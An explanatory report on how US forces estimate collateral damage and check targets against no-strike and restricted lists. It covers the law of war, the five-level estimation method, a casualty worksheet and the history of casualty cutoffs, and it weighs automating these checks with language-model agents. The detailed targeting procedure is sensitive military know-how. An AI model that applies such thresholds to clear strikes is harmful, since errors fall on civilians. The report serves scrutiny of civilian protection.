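# Automating collateral damage estimates and no-strike list checks in AI targeting systems

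## What are these checks, and what law do they serve?

Before US forces strike a target, they have to make a collateral damage estimate (CDE), an approximate figure for the harm the strike may do to civilians and civilian objects. They also have to check the target against two lists. A command's no-strike list (NSL) holds no-strike entities, which are sites, people, objects or networks, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, that attackers must leave alone because their function is civilian or otherwise protected. The restricted target list (RTL) holds lawful military targets that commanders may attack only within stated limits or with special approval. Software has done parts of this work for years. Systems built on language models could now do more of it, as steps in an automated sequence that runs from a proposed target towards a strike.

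Two Joint Chiefs of Staff documents set out the American procedure. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the instruction that governs both checks, and *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the general doctrine on choosing and attacking targets.

### One target on its way through

Teaching slides by Van Hoofstat (2017) include a card for a proposed target, a headquarters. The card lists the reason for attacking it (its loss would weaken one side's ability to attack civilians in Tripoli), the intelligence behind it (human sources and intercepted signals) and the weapon, a 500-pound bomb. The damage estimate is level 5, with 250 expected casualties by day and 12 by night. The only restriction on the card is to attack at night.

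A card like this sums up the work of several people. Under the American procedure, after someone nominates the headquarters, targeting staff ask whether the file on it is complete, intelligence analysts ask whether the evidence supports it, and reviewers of effects and legality ask whether an attack would further the commander's objectives. A Joint Staff briefing for government lawyers, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), lists the questions in that order. Staff also check the building against the no-strike and restricted lists. If the record shows a school there, the attack cannot normally go ahead until the regional commander or a delegate has changed the building's status.

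A trained analyst then draws the weapon's danger area on an image of the site, marks the buildings inside it that people could be using, and looks for a way to attack that spares them. For the target on this card, the time of the attack matters most. The result goes to a commander, who must decide whether twelve civilian casualties are acceptable given the headquarters' military value, and whether he or she has the authority to make that decision. Orders for an operation can set a casualty cutoff value (NCV), a number of expected civilian casualties above which the decision must go to a higher authority. Before the attack, someone confirms again that the building is the intended target, a step called positive identification, and staff check it against the latest no-strike list.

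### The three legal duties

These steps serve three duties in the law of war: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states all three.

Distinction is the duty to tell military targets apart from civilians and civilian property, and to attack only military targets (Article 48). Article 51 covers people. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), attackers may target only combatants, other fighters, and civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working headquarters easily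 meets this test, but a school meets it only while someone is using it for military purposes, such as storing arms, and only if attacking it then brings a definite military advantage. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian and that a normally civilian building is not serving the enemy's military action.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51 forbids an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the treaty doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage can justify. An attack expected to cause twelve civilian casualties might be lawful against a headquarters that is directing an assault on a city, but unlawful if most of the staff had abandoned it.

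The duty to take precautions, in Article 57, governs how an attack is planned and carried out. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define feasible precautions as those that are practicable on the information reasonably available at the time, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. The duty applies even where harm would not be excessive. If attacking the headquarters at night would achieve the same military result, planners cannot attack by day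 and defend 250 casualties as proportionate.

The United States signed the Protocol in December 1977 but never ratified it, while 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States accepts much of the Protocol as customary international law, meaning rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them from a sense of legal obligation. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I* (2011), a review of official American references, notes that there is no single authoritative list of the provisions it accepts, so the full extent is hard to determine. But it fairly clearly accepts the core rules, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat both feasible precautions and the ban on excessive harm as requirements of the law of war in the 2015 instruction.

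A long-standing disagreement over whether customary law contains a presumption of civilian status narrowed in July 2023, when the Defense Department revised its Law of War Manual. The department had previously held in the manual that there was no such presumption, and the Joint Chiefs had argued in 1985 that one would protect guerrillas and make operations harder to defend in public. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, and the department presents this as its view of customary law. James Schoettler, in the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024), called the reversal remarkable and asked whether it represents the view of the US government or only of the department. The same update added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets, according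 to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). Under the presumption, an automated check cannot treat an empty search result as information that a building is military.

Lawyers also differ over which duty a given check serves. One paragraph of NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine combines the duty to distinguish, the duty to minimise civilian harm, and a call for particular care near entities on the no-strike list. The United States entered a reservation, stating that the obligation to minimise collateral damage comes from proportionality and is unrelated to distinction. However, the Protocol places that obligation among the precautions, and the American instruction itself links the estimate to feasible precautions. The checks do not match the duties one to one, so passing a check does not show that the attacker has met a particular duty.

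### List check, estimate and legal judgement

The checks and the law behind them raise three questions that need different kinds of answer: whether the site is protected or restricted, what harm an attack is likely to cause, and whether that harm would be excessive.

In the list check, staff compare the no-strike list, the restricted list and the joint target list (JTL) whenever one of them changes. The JTL holds approved military targets that carry no restrictions. The search for conflicts between a proposed target and the protected or restricted sites is called deconfliction. A restriction may forbid a particular weapon, such as cluster munitions, or require a call to another agency before a strike. The doctrine's example of a target that might need restricting is a set of mobile phone towers that the enemy uses and friendly forces also depend on.

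The no-strike list and the law do not always protect the same sites. Commands list some sites to preserve relations with allies or local people, and a listed school can become a lawful target if fighters move in. An unlisted hospital has the same legal protection as a listed one, so the instruction has analysts search imagery for objects that the list lacks. A dual-use site, such as a power station that supplies both an army and a city, is a valid military target, but civilians inside it still count toward the estimate of civilian casualties.

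The collateral damage estimate is a prediction that analysts make with the collateral damage methodology (CDM), a joint procedure with five levels. The result is a rating or, at the last level, a number of casualties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts and commanders against treating these values as ground truth. They add that the methodology neither limits nor increases anyone's obligations under the law of war, and that nobody should use it as the sole justification for delaying fire on a lawful target.

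The legal judgement depends on the military value of the attack, which neither the list nor the estimate includes. A commander makes this judgement with advice from a military lawyer. The casualty cutoff value can't replace it, because the cutoff determines who decides on an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. If the estimate is above the cutoff, the decision goes up the chain of command, in some cases to the Secretary of Defense or the President, who may still approve the attack. Expected harm below the cutoff can still be excessive if the target has little military value.

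The instruction reduces the whole methodology to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there protected objects, civilians or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that excessive for the advantage expected, and does the decision need to go higher?

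The list check helps with question 2, and the estimate answers 3 and 4. Question 5 is the legal judgement, along with a question about authority. The answer to question 1 comes from outside both checks. In the 2009 briefing it was a question for the person making the estimate ("Can I PID the object I want to affect?"). The Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded it in 2015 because identification is not primarily the damage analyst's job, and the analyst only confirms that somebody has done it. Even a careful estimate is of little use if the target is misidentified, and a footnote in the 2015 instruction attributes most collateral damage incidents to that error.

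Even a good collateral damage estimate is "not the only input to a commander's decision making", according to the instruction. Objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement, risk to friendly forces and strategic risk also count, and any of them may outweigh the estimate. The Joint Chiefs allow that collateral damage may instead override the other factors.

### Where the checks fall in the targeting cycle

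American forces organise this work in a joint targeting cycle of six phases. The table lists each phase's purpose, based on the Joint Staff's briefing, and its checks.

| Phase | Purpose | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | What is our goal? | Commanders set the rules, including restrictions and approval levels |
| 2. Target development | Which targets must we engage to reach it? | Vetting, validation and comparison with the lists |
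| 3. Capabilities analysis | What is the best means? | Choice of weapon and collateral damage estimate |
| 4. Commander's decision | Approval | Judgement on expected harm; referral upwards if needed |
| 5. Planning and execution | Carrying out the attack | Renewed identification; check against the latest no-strike list |
| 6. Assessment | Are we achieving our goal? | Assessment of the damage actually done, civilian damage included |

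Vetting and validation are separate steps. In vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the target matches the description in its file. In validation, a board or similar body decides whether attacking it complies with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. In the 2009 briefing, the agencies vote and advise on each target. By 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made vetting optional and intended it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or possible dual use, on the ground that vetting every target would significantly strain the agencies' capacity. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, an analysis by the US watchdog group POGO, says the doctrine requires a military lawyer to be available at every step, but holds the commander who validates a target responsible for its legality.

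The phases can overlap, and their pace varies widely. Deliberate targeting deals with planned targets, while dynamic targeting deals with those that appear too late for ordinary planning, usually within the current 24 hours. The same general standards apply to both, but in dynamic targeting staff may know less about the target when the attack begins. When time is very short, an air controller, a forward observer or the aircrew may make the damage estimate verbally. The instruction describes this as a degraded mode that can increase risk.

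### Agents and automated sequences

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text in response to requests. A language-model agent is a language model that plans steps, calls other software and acts on the results with little human input between steps. In an automated sequence of targeting steps, the output of each step becomes the input of the next. An agent might read an intelligence report, extract the coordinates of a headquarters, query the no-strike list, pass the building's outline to an estimation program, repeat the estimate for a smaller bomb, write a summary and forward it for approval. People now do each of these steps, either by themselves or with the help of a tool.

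A gate is a check that a target must pass before it can move to the next step. The American procedure already has gates, since the damage estimate stops without positive identification or confirmation that the target is a valid military one. The main danger at a gate is a false clearance, in which the check shows no conflict even though a protected site or civilians are there. When few people are involved in the sequence, the weapon may arrive before anyone looks at that target again.

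Vetting is optional because analysts are scarce. Software could vet every target and repeat the comparison each time a list changes. But analysts also have duties that are harder to automate, such as searching an image for a building missing from the list, or telling the commander which assumptions the estimate depends on. What do commanders and civilians gain and lose when software runs these checks?

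## How does the US method produce an estimate of civilian harm?

To make a collateral damage estimate, an analyst mostly compares the distance at which a weapon could seriously hurt people or damage buildings with the distance from the target to the nearest civilian building or gathering place. If the first distance is shorter, the analyst rates the risk "low" and stops. Otherwise, the analyst rates it "high" and repeats the comparison with finer data and tighter conditions on the attack. The analyst usually calculates a number of casualties only after these comparisons have not produced a "low" rating.

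The full method is public only in old versions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued one in February 2009 and revised it in December 2015. The current version, CJCSI 3160.01E, is not public, but a footnote in the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) gives its date as 31 July 2024. The school, which trains American analysts, still teaches five levels under their 2015 names, and its students still use tables of radii and a casualty worksheet, so the outline of the method has survived. At least one detail has changed, because the Pentagon dropped the casualty cutoff value in 2018, and others may have too. This section describes the 2015 version unless it gives another date.

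### The radius and the hazard area

The collateral effects radius combines the reach of a weapon's main effects (fragments, blast or debris) with an allowance for the weapon missing its target. A joint technical group on munitions effectiveness derives the radii from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models, and publishes them in tables.

The allowance for missing covers two errors. Delivery error is the radius of the circle in which 90 per cent of weapons should land around the aimpoint. Target location error is the radius of the circle that contains the target's true position 90 per cent of the time. The technical group combines them as a root sum of squares:

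total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

If the two errors were 3 and 4 metres, for example, the total would be 5 metres rather than 7, because they seldom both reach their full size in the same direction. Since these are 90 per cent figures, some weapons will land outside the allowance. The group compensates by rounding the radii up and, for guided weapons, by using the error of the least accurate guidance system.

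The analyst measures the radius outward from the aimpoint or the target's outline, and the ground it covers is the collateral hazard area. Then the analyst looks inside that area for collateral objects, meaning civilian buildings, vehicles and other things that don't support the enemy's fighting capability.

When the target is a moving vehicle, nobody knows exactly where it will be when the weapon detonates, so the analyst may instead draw the radius around each civilian building along the likely route. The rating is low only if the analyst is reasonably confident that the vehicle will be outside all of those areas when the weapon detonates.

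### Level 1: eight steps

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call Level 1 the most important and most complex part of the method, since every later level depends on the information it produces. The analyst has to:

1. Confirm that someone has positively identified the target. If nobody has, the process stops.
2. Define the target's location and outline, and separate its military parts from their civilian surroundings.
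3. Confirm that the target has passed validation. If it has not, the process stops.
4. Decide whether the target is dual-use. If it is, a Level 5 casualty estimate is compulsory.
5. Draw the hazard area, using one radius large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory.
6. Search the area for collateral objects and human shields.
7. Check whether the target, or anything near it, could release a chemical, biological or radioactive plume.
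8. Check whether the attack could do widespread, long-term or severe harm to health or the environment, for example through flooding or uncontrollable fire.

These steps answer the first two of the five basic questions behind the method: whether someone has identified the target, and what lies within range.

Step 6 requires the most visual inspection. Analysts must include even small structures unless they are clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a building with no roof. They must also include tents, and if they can't establish how many people use a tent, they apply the population density for a poor rural house. They count people whom the enemy is using as shields against their will or without their knowledge, and people whose status as shields is unclear. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff explicitly excluded voluntary shields because they considered such people to be taking a direct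 part in hostilities. If the imagery is old, the analyst has to tell the commander that this adds risk.

Steps 7 and 8 can bring in other agencies. Refineries, fertiliser plants and paper mills are among the possible sources of a plume. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency models the plume if such a plant is the target, or if the analyst finds no way to keep the weapon's effects off a plant nearby. The analyst then adds the agency's casualty figure to the total. If the analyst does find a way to protect a nearby plant, the modelling is optional, but the final graphic shown to the commander must still include a warning about the danger of hitting the plant by mistake.

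### Levels 2 to 4: shrinking the area

If the Level 1 result is "high", the analyst asks the third basic question, whether a different weapon or method could spare the civilian objects and still achieve the purpose. Each further level adds a condition to the attack, which usually allows a smaller hazard area.

| Level | What the analyst examines | Threshold | What a "low" rating allows |
|---|---|---|---|
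| 1. Initial | Everything within reach of almost any weapon | Under 10% probability of a serious wound | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. General | Guided weapons as a class | Same | Guided weapons only |
| 3. Weaponeering | A particular warhead and how it detonates | Same | The weapon and settings analysed |
| 4. Refined | How well nearby buildings resist blast | Under 1% structural damage | The same, usually with detonation below ground or inside the target |
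| 5. Casualty | How many civilians the attack may hurt | The casualty cutoff value | The attack as analysed, sometimes only at certain hours |

A "low" rating is therefore valid only under its conditions. If the crew changes the weapon or its settings, they need a new estimate. The conditions can also make an attack less likely to succeed or more dangerous for the people carrying it out, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect commanders to weigh those risks against the risk to civilians. A facility with several aimpoints takes the highest rating among them.

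Some targets do not go through the levels in order. Estimates for unguided weapons skip Level 2. If the Level 3 area contains an open-air civilian gathering place, such as a cemetery, the target goes to Level 5, although analysts may still need Level 4 for the buildings nearby. A quick estimate in the field normally cannot use Level 4, and someone in the approval chain must be a certified analyst.

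The 10 per cent threshold refers to a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. A serious wound is one that needs treatment at a medical facility. A "low" rating still leaves some risk, because a person just outside the line may face a danger only slightly below the threshold. If 30 people stood there and the weapon landed at the limit of its allowed error in their direction, two or three could be seriously wounded even though the rating was correct under the rules.

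Weapons tests can show how the risk falls with distance, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), a publication of the French joint doctrine centre, explicitly assigns this decision to the defence staff, which sets the acceptable probability of injury or death for civilians. It gives 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent probabilities of death as examples. The American threshold concerns serious wounds, so the figures are not directly comparable. A programmer who builds either threshold into software is also building in a policy decision about acceptable risk.

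At Level 4 the analyst assesses damage to buildings instead of the danger to people in the open. The weapon normally has to explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. The method assumes that civilians are indoors, where collapsing structures and debris are the main danger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the threshold inconsistently, as less than 1 per cent structural damage in the overview and as less than a 1 per cent probability of such damage in the detailed procedure. They also acknowledge that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by blast, although operations had shown that it was a significant hazard to civilians.

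Level 4 requires more judgement than the earlier levels. The analyst has to classify the construction of nearby buildings, which takes time and good intelligence, or record the type as "unknown" and use an average value. The analyst also chooses whether to base the radius on the nearest building or the weakest one, or to treat each building separately, and this choice can change the casualty estimate. Two competent analysts could follow the method properly and reach different numbers, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as "simple and repeatable". For this reason, analysts must keep to one technique and tell the commander which assumptions they made.

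### Level 5: the casualty worksheet

When no earlier level yields a "low", or when the target is dual-use, the analyst fills in a worksheet with a line for each affected building or outdoor area. Each line needs four things:

- the total floor area, which is length times width times number of floors
- the share of it within the relevant radius, to the nearest 5 per cent
- the number of people per 1,000 square feet by day, by night and during special events, from a table for the region
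- a casualty factor, the fraction of those people likely to become casualties

The factor has only two possible values. It is 1.0 for people outdoors, and for a building that the inner half of the radius touches. It is 0.25 for a building that only the outer half touches. The estimate for each line is then:

casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The analyst totals the lines for each time of day, adds any human shields and figures from other agencies, and rounds the result up to a whole number.

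Suppose a headquarters stands near a school and a block of flats, and only the outer half of the radius reaches either building. All numbers in this example are invented.

| | School | Flats |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 100 × 50 ft × 2 floors = 10,000 sq ft | 100 × 40 ft × 5 floors = 20,000 sq ft |
| Share affected | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Affected area | 5,000 sq ft | 4,000 sq ft |
| People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | 20 / 0 | 2 / 5 |
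| Casualty factor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimate by day | 5 × 20 × 0.25 = 25 | 4 × 2 × 0.25 = 2 |
| Estimate by night | 5 × 0 × 0.25 = 0 | 4 × 5 × 0.25 = 5 |

The total is 27 casualties by day and 5 by night. If the cutoff is 10, the target is rated "5 low" with the restriction "night attack only". With a cutoff of 30, the rating would be low at any hour, and with a cutoff of 3 it would be high. At this level, "low" means only that the estimate is no higher than a chosen limit, which may allow many casualties.

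Errors in the inputs, even small ones, can change the estimate a great deal. If the outline of the flats on the map is slightly wrong and the inner half of the radius touches the building, the casualty factor rises from 0.25 to 1.0 and the night estimate for the flats from 5 to 20. Or suppose that 60 displaced people are sleeping in the school, spread evenly over both floors. The true night density is then 6 per 1,000 square feet, which adds 7.5 casualties and brings the night total to 13 after rounding. A table that lists schools as empty at night would leave these people out, and the attack would go ahead at night rated "low" when it should have been rated "high".

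The Joint Chiefs of Staff let analysts address this problem by replacing the table's population densities with current intelligence, including pattern-of-life data (observations of when people come and go). The refined estimate is valid only while the observation continues. For a dual-use target, analysts count everyone inside as a civilian casualty unless they have more specific intelligence.

The estimate combines injured and dead civilians; in the 2009 wording, the question was how many the attack would injure or kill. A commander who reads "5" therefore cannot tell from the worksheet whether to expect five deaths or five injuries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that nobody should ever present the figure as a precise "casualty count", and they warn more generally against treating estimates as ground truth. They also require analysts to tell the commander about the errors and uncertainties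 behind any measures for reducing harm, including how reliable the supporting information is.

### The casualty cutoff value

Until 2018, a Level 5 rating was high if the estimate exceeded the casualty cutoff value at every time of day, and low otherwise.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, described the origin of the cutoff to the trade publication Defense Daily. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car with four people around him. Gersten, who ran the drone operations cell, thought the four were bodyguards. A lawyer at US Central Command objected that nobody could prove it and stopped the strike, and Omar drove away. Several months later, the command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. Gersten said the limits were meant to settle arguments with lawyers, so that if the limit was six and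 four people were present, the commander could go ahead.

The limit varied by period and by target. According to Defense Daily, it was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules became looser at the end of 2016. Gersten gave 30 as the value for Osama bin Laden and zero as typical for a low-level commander.

Referring strikes above the limit was meant to add a second judgement. Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15. He said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. This is one officer's recollection, which he offered as an example of trust in commanders. If it is accurate, referral added little scrutiny in those cases.

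In 2021 a Pentagon spokesman told the publication that the department had stopped using cutoff values in 2018 and had removed them from doctrine because it found them neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replied that having a number at least forced people to discuss how much harm was acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, said there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that the zero limit went far beyond what the law required and prolonged the war, which gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

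Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, made a more basic objection, that comparing an estimate with a limit has little point if commanders cannot trust the estimate. His objection applies to any automated rule that clears a target when predicted casualties are below a set number.

It is unclear what has replaced the cutoff. Garlasco said a broader practice of civilian harm mitigation had taken over, with training, casualty tracking and investigations. In 2021 officials had not decided whether a planned policy on civilian harm would restore a numerical limit or introduce an alternative. The 2024 instruction is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how analysts now distinguish a "5 low" from a "5 high", or whether they still use those terms.

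### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude several kinds of harm from the estimate, including harm to people whose presence no one can predict, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars. Analysts must still count crowds that intelligence could foresee, such as those at a football match, at a parade or in rush-hour traffic. The estimate therefore depends on what has been observed, and a street that is full every evening adds nothing to the total if no one has watched it.

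The estimate also assumes that the weapon works as designed. The radius includes the normal scatter of a working weapon, but the estimate makes no allowance for a failed guidance system, an unknown delivery error or a crew that changes its tactics during the attack.

Secondary explosions, in which the strike sets off munitions or fuel at the target, are a third exclusion. The Joint Chiefs did not list them as an exclusion in 2009 but had added them by 2015, saying that nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage, and had told commanders to stay aware of the extra risk. The estimate for a strike on a weapons store therefore omits what may be the largest explosion. The Intercept (2022) reported on the documents for a strike on an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The estimate identified a shed as the only civilian structure at risk, but the explosion damaged the surrounding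 neighbourhood. The chief of targets wrote afterwards that secondary effects were "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy".

An analyst who knows that a building is full of explosives also knows that the standard radius is too small, even if the exact number of casualties may be impossible to predict. The method could handle this as it handles the risk of a plume from a chemical plant, which triggers a separate model and a compulsory warning. The 2015 instruction has no similar step for an arms depot, only general advice to the commander.

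Attacks with tank guns, machine guns or aircraft cannon of up to 105 mm do not require an estimate, because the danger to civilians from these weapons comes more from the spread of the rounds than from their explosive force. The law of war still applies to these attacks. The tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil, but the dangerous distance can be significantly greater on flat, open ground.

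The worksheet also has no line for people who suffer because a service fails. For a power station, the analyst counts people inside it and in nearby buildings, but not patients in a distant hospital that loses electricity. CICDE gives a nearly identical example and asks French planners to make a particular effort to estimate such indirect consequences.

The Joint Chiefs forbid the use of the method for live-fire training, because it accepts more risk than they would allow in an exercise.

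### Who makes the estimates

Certified analysts produce the formal estimates. Their qualification course at the Joint Targeting School takes about 40 hours over five days, including 18.5 hours of lectures, 12 hours of practical exercises and two hours of preparation. Students take a one-hour written exam and a 90-minute practical exam, which is extended to 105 minutes if they use a calculator. They must score at least 80 per cent on each exam, and those who fail either one must repeat the whole course. A NATO-run school and schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same material.

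The course teaches the method more than the software. An introduction to automated estimation takes one hour, comes after the exams and is not required for qualification. Graduates should therefore understand what a program is doing when it draws an area or multiplies a density, which helps them spot a wrong answer. They learn to use the software on the job. Before making estimates for real operations, they must show that they can use their unit's software and make accurate estimates under the supervision of a certified analyst. Anyone who does no estimates for a year must recertify.

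### How accurate have past estimates been?

No public study compares a large set of American estimates with the casualties that followed. In 2018, Larry Lewis and a co-author wrote in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data". They proposed comparing estimates with operational results and looking for situations in which the model is systematically wrong. A 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, which Lewis had worked on, had already called for such a check, according to Defense Daily.

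The tables draw on weapons tests and combat observations, which provide evidence about how far fragments fly and how walls respond to blast. This evidence is much less useful for estimating whether a given building held 5 people or 50, which is often the larger uncertainty. Garlasco told Defense Daily that when he worked on targeting for Iraq in 2003, his team used historical census figures, which he believed to be very old.

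Pentagon officials have defended the process as rigorous and say they regularly update it with analysis of weapons and strikes. In 2021 their spokesman said that producing statistics on how well one estimation tool reduces civilian casualties was generally impractical, because many other factors, including the enemy's actions, affect the outcome. Lewis strongly disagreed and said that researchers had observed differences between predicted and actual damage. The two were partly answering different questions. Showing that a tool has saved lives is hard because it requires knowing what would have happened without the tool, whereas checking a forecast requires only the forecast and a reliable count of what happened.

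The difficult part of checking an estimate is counting the people actually killed. Garlasco said that the military never compares expected deaths with actual ones because ground investigations ended in 2015, and that the few comparisons that may exist rest on incomplete inquiries. Without site visits or interviews with survivors, analysts may record that a strike matched its estimate of zero deaths only because nobody found the bodies. A model trained on such records would learn to repeat the error.

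The method could overestimate or underestimate civilian harm. It rounds radii up, assumes the worst guidance error and applies a factor of 1.0 to everyone outdoors, which all raise the estimate. Unseen passers-by, displaced families, malfunctions and secondary explosions make it too low. Lewis and his co-author allowed for both possibilities, and noted that correcting an overestimate would give commanders more freedom to act. Lewis was more definite about strikes on buildings, telling Defense Daily of "a systematic problem" in which they cause casualties that nobody anticipated during approval.

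The publication's example was a 2017 strike on two snipers in Mosul, in which the bomb set off explosives planted by Islamic State and more than 100 civilians died. The strike illustrates Lewis's point about approval, but it does not test the five levels, because planners had not made even an informal estimate just before it. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) used internal military documents to argue that civilian casualties had become a regular result of the American way of war. An error rate cannot be calculated from failures alone, because it also requires data on the strikes in which the estimate was right.

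Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by people who have served in military operations, defends the existing safeguards but admits that perspective can bias both sides of the debate. A systematic comparison would help to settle the matter. None had been done when Lewis spoke to Defense Daily, and he thought this was because no office was responsible for promoting the work and it had no dedicated resources.

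## How is a no-strike list built, checked and kept current?

Staff at a regional command build a no-strike list mostly by searching a central intelligence database for sites with certain function codes, such as the code for schools, and saving the results. They then add or remove entries by hand. A planner or a program later compares each proposed target with the list. The comparison can find a school only if someone has reported it, entered it under the right code, plotted it in the right place and sent out the updated list.

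The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the procedure in their 2015 instruction. The procedure relies on the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which holds intelligence on foreign militaries and infrastructure. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains this database and has been working on a replacement since 2018.

### From a report to a database record

Suppose a primary school for soldiers' children opens inside the fence of an army base, on the edge of a town of 30,000 people. The steps in this example come from the instruction. An aid organisation that supplies the school tells an American embassy about it, and the embassy informs the regional command. The Joint Chiefs give people outside the Defense Department a key role in locating civilian sites, and they warn commands that such information may arrive by fax, phone, email or in person rather than through the official web portal.

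Each regional commander should appoint one no-strike coordinator to manage the process. If the embassy has no access to the database, the coordinator enters the nomination. The nomination should give the date, the country, the school's name, its coordinates and their accuracy, its perimeter and, if known, how many people work there and when. It also needs a function code, which determines which intelligence centre receives it. That centre confirms the code and approves the entry. An analyst at the command also verifies the entry.

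The school also needs its own identifier in the database, usually a number and a suffix. Because it stands on a base, analysts must give it a separate record and link that record to the base. Otherwise it would appear only as another building inside the base's outline.

The Joint Chiefs require protected sites to be located as accurately as targets. They rank the imagery that analysts may use for coordinates and warn that the coarser sources, including image sets with 5-metre and 10-metre resolution, are not accurate enough for automated damage estimation.

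They are less consistent about outlines. One passage tells commands to "encourage" intelligence producers to supply an accurate outline, while another says that every facility must have corner points as well as a centre. Without an outline, software can miss a conflict. Suppose that a weapon's radius is 50 metres, and that the school's nearest wall is 40 metres from the aimpoint but its centre is 70 metres away. A program that has only the centre point will not detect that part of the school is within the radius.

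### Function codes and the two categories

Every facility in the database has a five-digit code for its function. The code for ordinary primary and secondary schools is 49610, and nurseries and madrassas have their own codes in the same series. The Joint Chiefs also sort protected facilities into two categories by sensitivity.

Category I, the more sensitive, includes embassies, religious and cultural sites, the property of aid organisations, schools, refugee camps, prisons, dams and medical facilities, including military ones. Category II contains most other civilian sites, such as homes, markets, stadiums, power stations, banks and food stores. It also includes family housing on military bases. A site's category does not show whether it is civilian, since an apartment block in Category II is as much a civilian object as a school in Category I.

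Staff start a list by searching for a core set of codes that the law of war requires them to include. The Joint Chiefs call the resulting list "rudimentary" and expect commands to add other codes to suit the operation. The table shows how the core search treats some common sites.

| Code | Function | Category | In the core search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49610 | Primary and secondary schools | I | Yes |
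| 43410 | Hospitals | I | Yes |
| 77612 | Mosques | I | Yes |
| 84002 | Facilities that support human space flight | I | No |
| 43123 | Water towers | II | Yes |
| 49720 | Apartment complexes | II | No |
| 77120 | Markets | II | No |
| 43600 | Fire stations | II | No |

A list that contains only the core codes therefore leaves out apartment blocks and markets, although both may be full of civilians. The description of Category I covers any plant that could release toxic chemicals, but the only codes given for that group are for nuclear power stations, water treatment works and sewage works. A search by code would miss a pesticide factory, so the analyst making the damage estimate would have to notice it.

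The rules for generating lists automatically apply only to sites with geographic coordinates, so protected people, online accounts and computer networks may need manual entry. A network can belong on the list because it supports a hospital, for example, and that is not evident from its code alone.

### Three lists and the checks between them

| List | What it holds | What a match means |
|---|---|---|
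| No-strike list | Protected sites, people, objects and networks | No attack unless the entry's status changes or an exception applies |
| Restricted target list | Lawful targets with limits on how or when to attack | Attack only within the limits, or with the approval named in the entry |
| Joint target list | Approved lawful targets without restrictions | Forces may plan an attack, subject to the remaining checks |

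An entry on the restricted list identifies the target and gives the limits on attacking it, the reason for them, the command or agency that asked for them and the person who can approve an attack. A commander might restrict a radio station because friendly intelligence is listening to it, or a fuel depot because burning it would poison a river. The Joint Chiefs insist on keeping this list separate from the no-strike list, because everything on it is a lawful target. A program that merged the two would either forbid lawful attacks or treat a hospital as a target that could be attacked with approval.

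Nothing on the no-strike list should also be on the joint target list or the restricted target list, so an overlap points to an error or an unfinished change of status. Staff also compare the two target lists with each other so that nobody overlooks a restriction on a target. In dynamic targeting, staff must check each new target against the no-strike list.

The school on the base shows why a program needs to match more than identification numbers. The base belongs on the joint target list and the school on the no-strike list, but the two may share a number. Only the suffix, the function code and usually the name would then distinguish them. A program that matched numbers alone would raise an alert for every attack on the base, and staff might get used to dismissing it.

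If the target is an ammunition store 60 metres from the school, comparing its identity with the list will show no conflict, because the store is not a protected site. Finding the school requires searching the surrounding area, which is part of the damage estimate.

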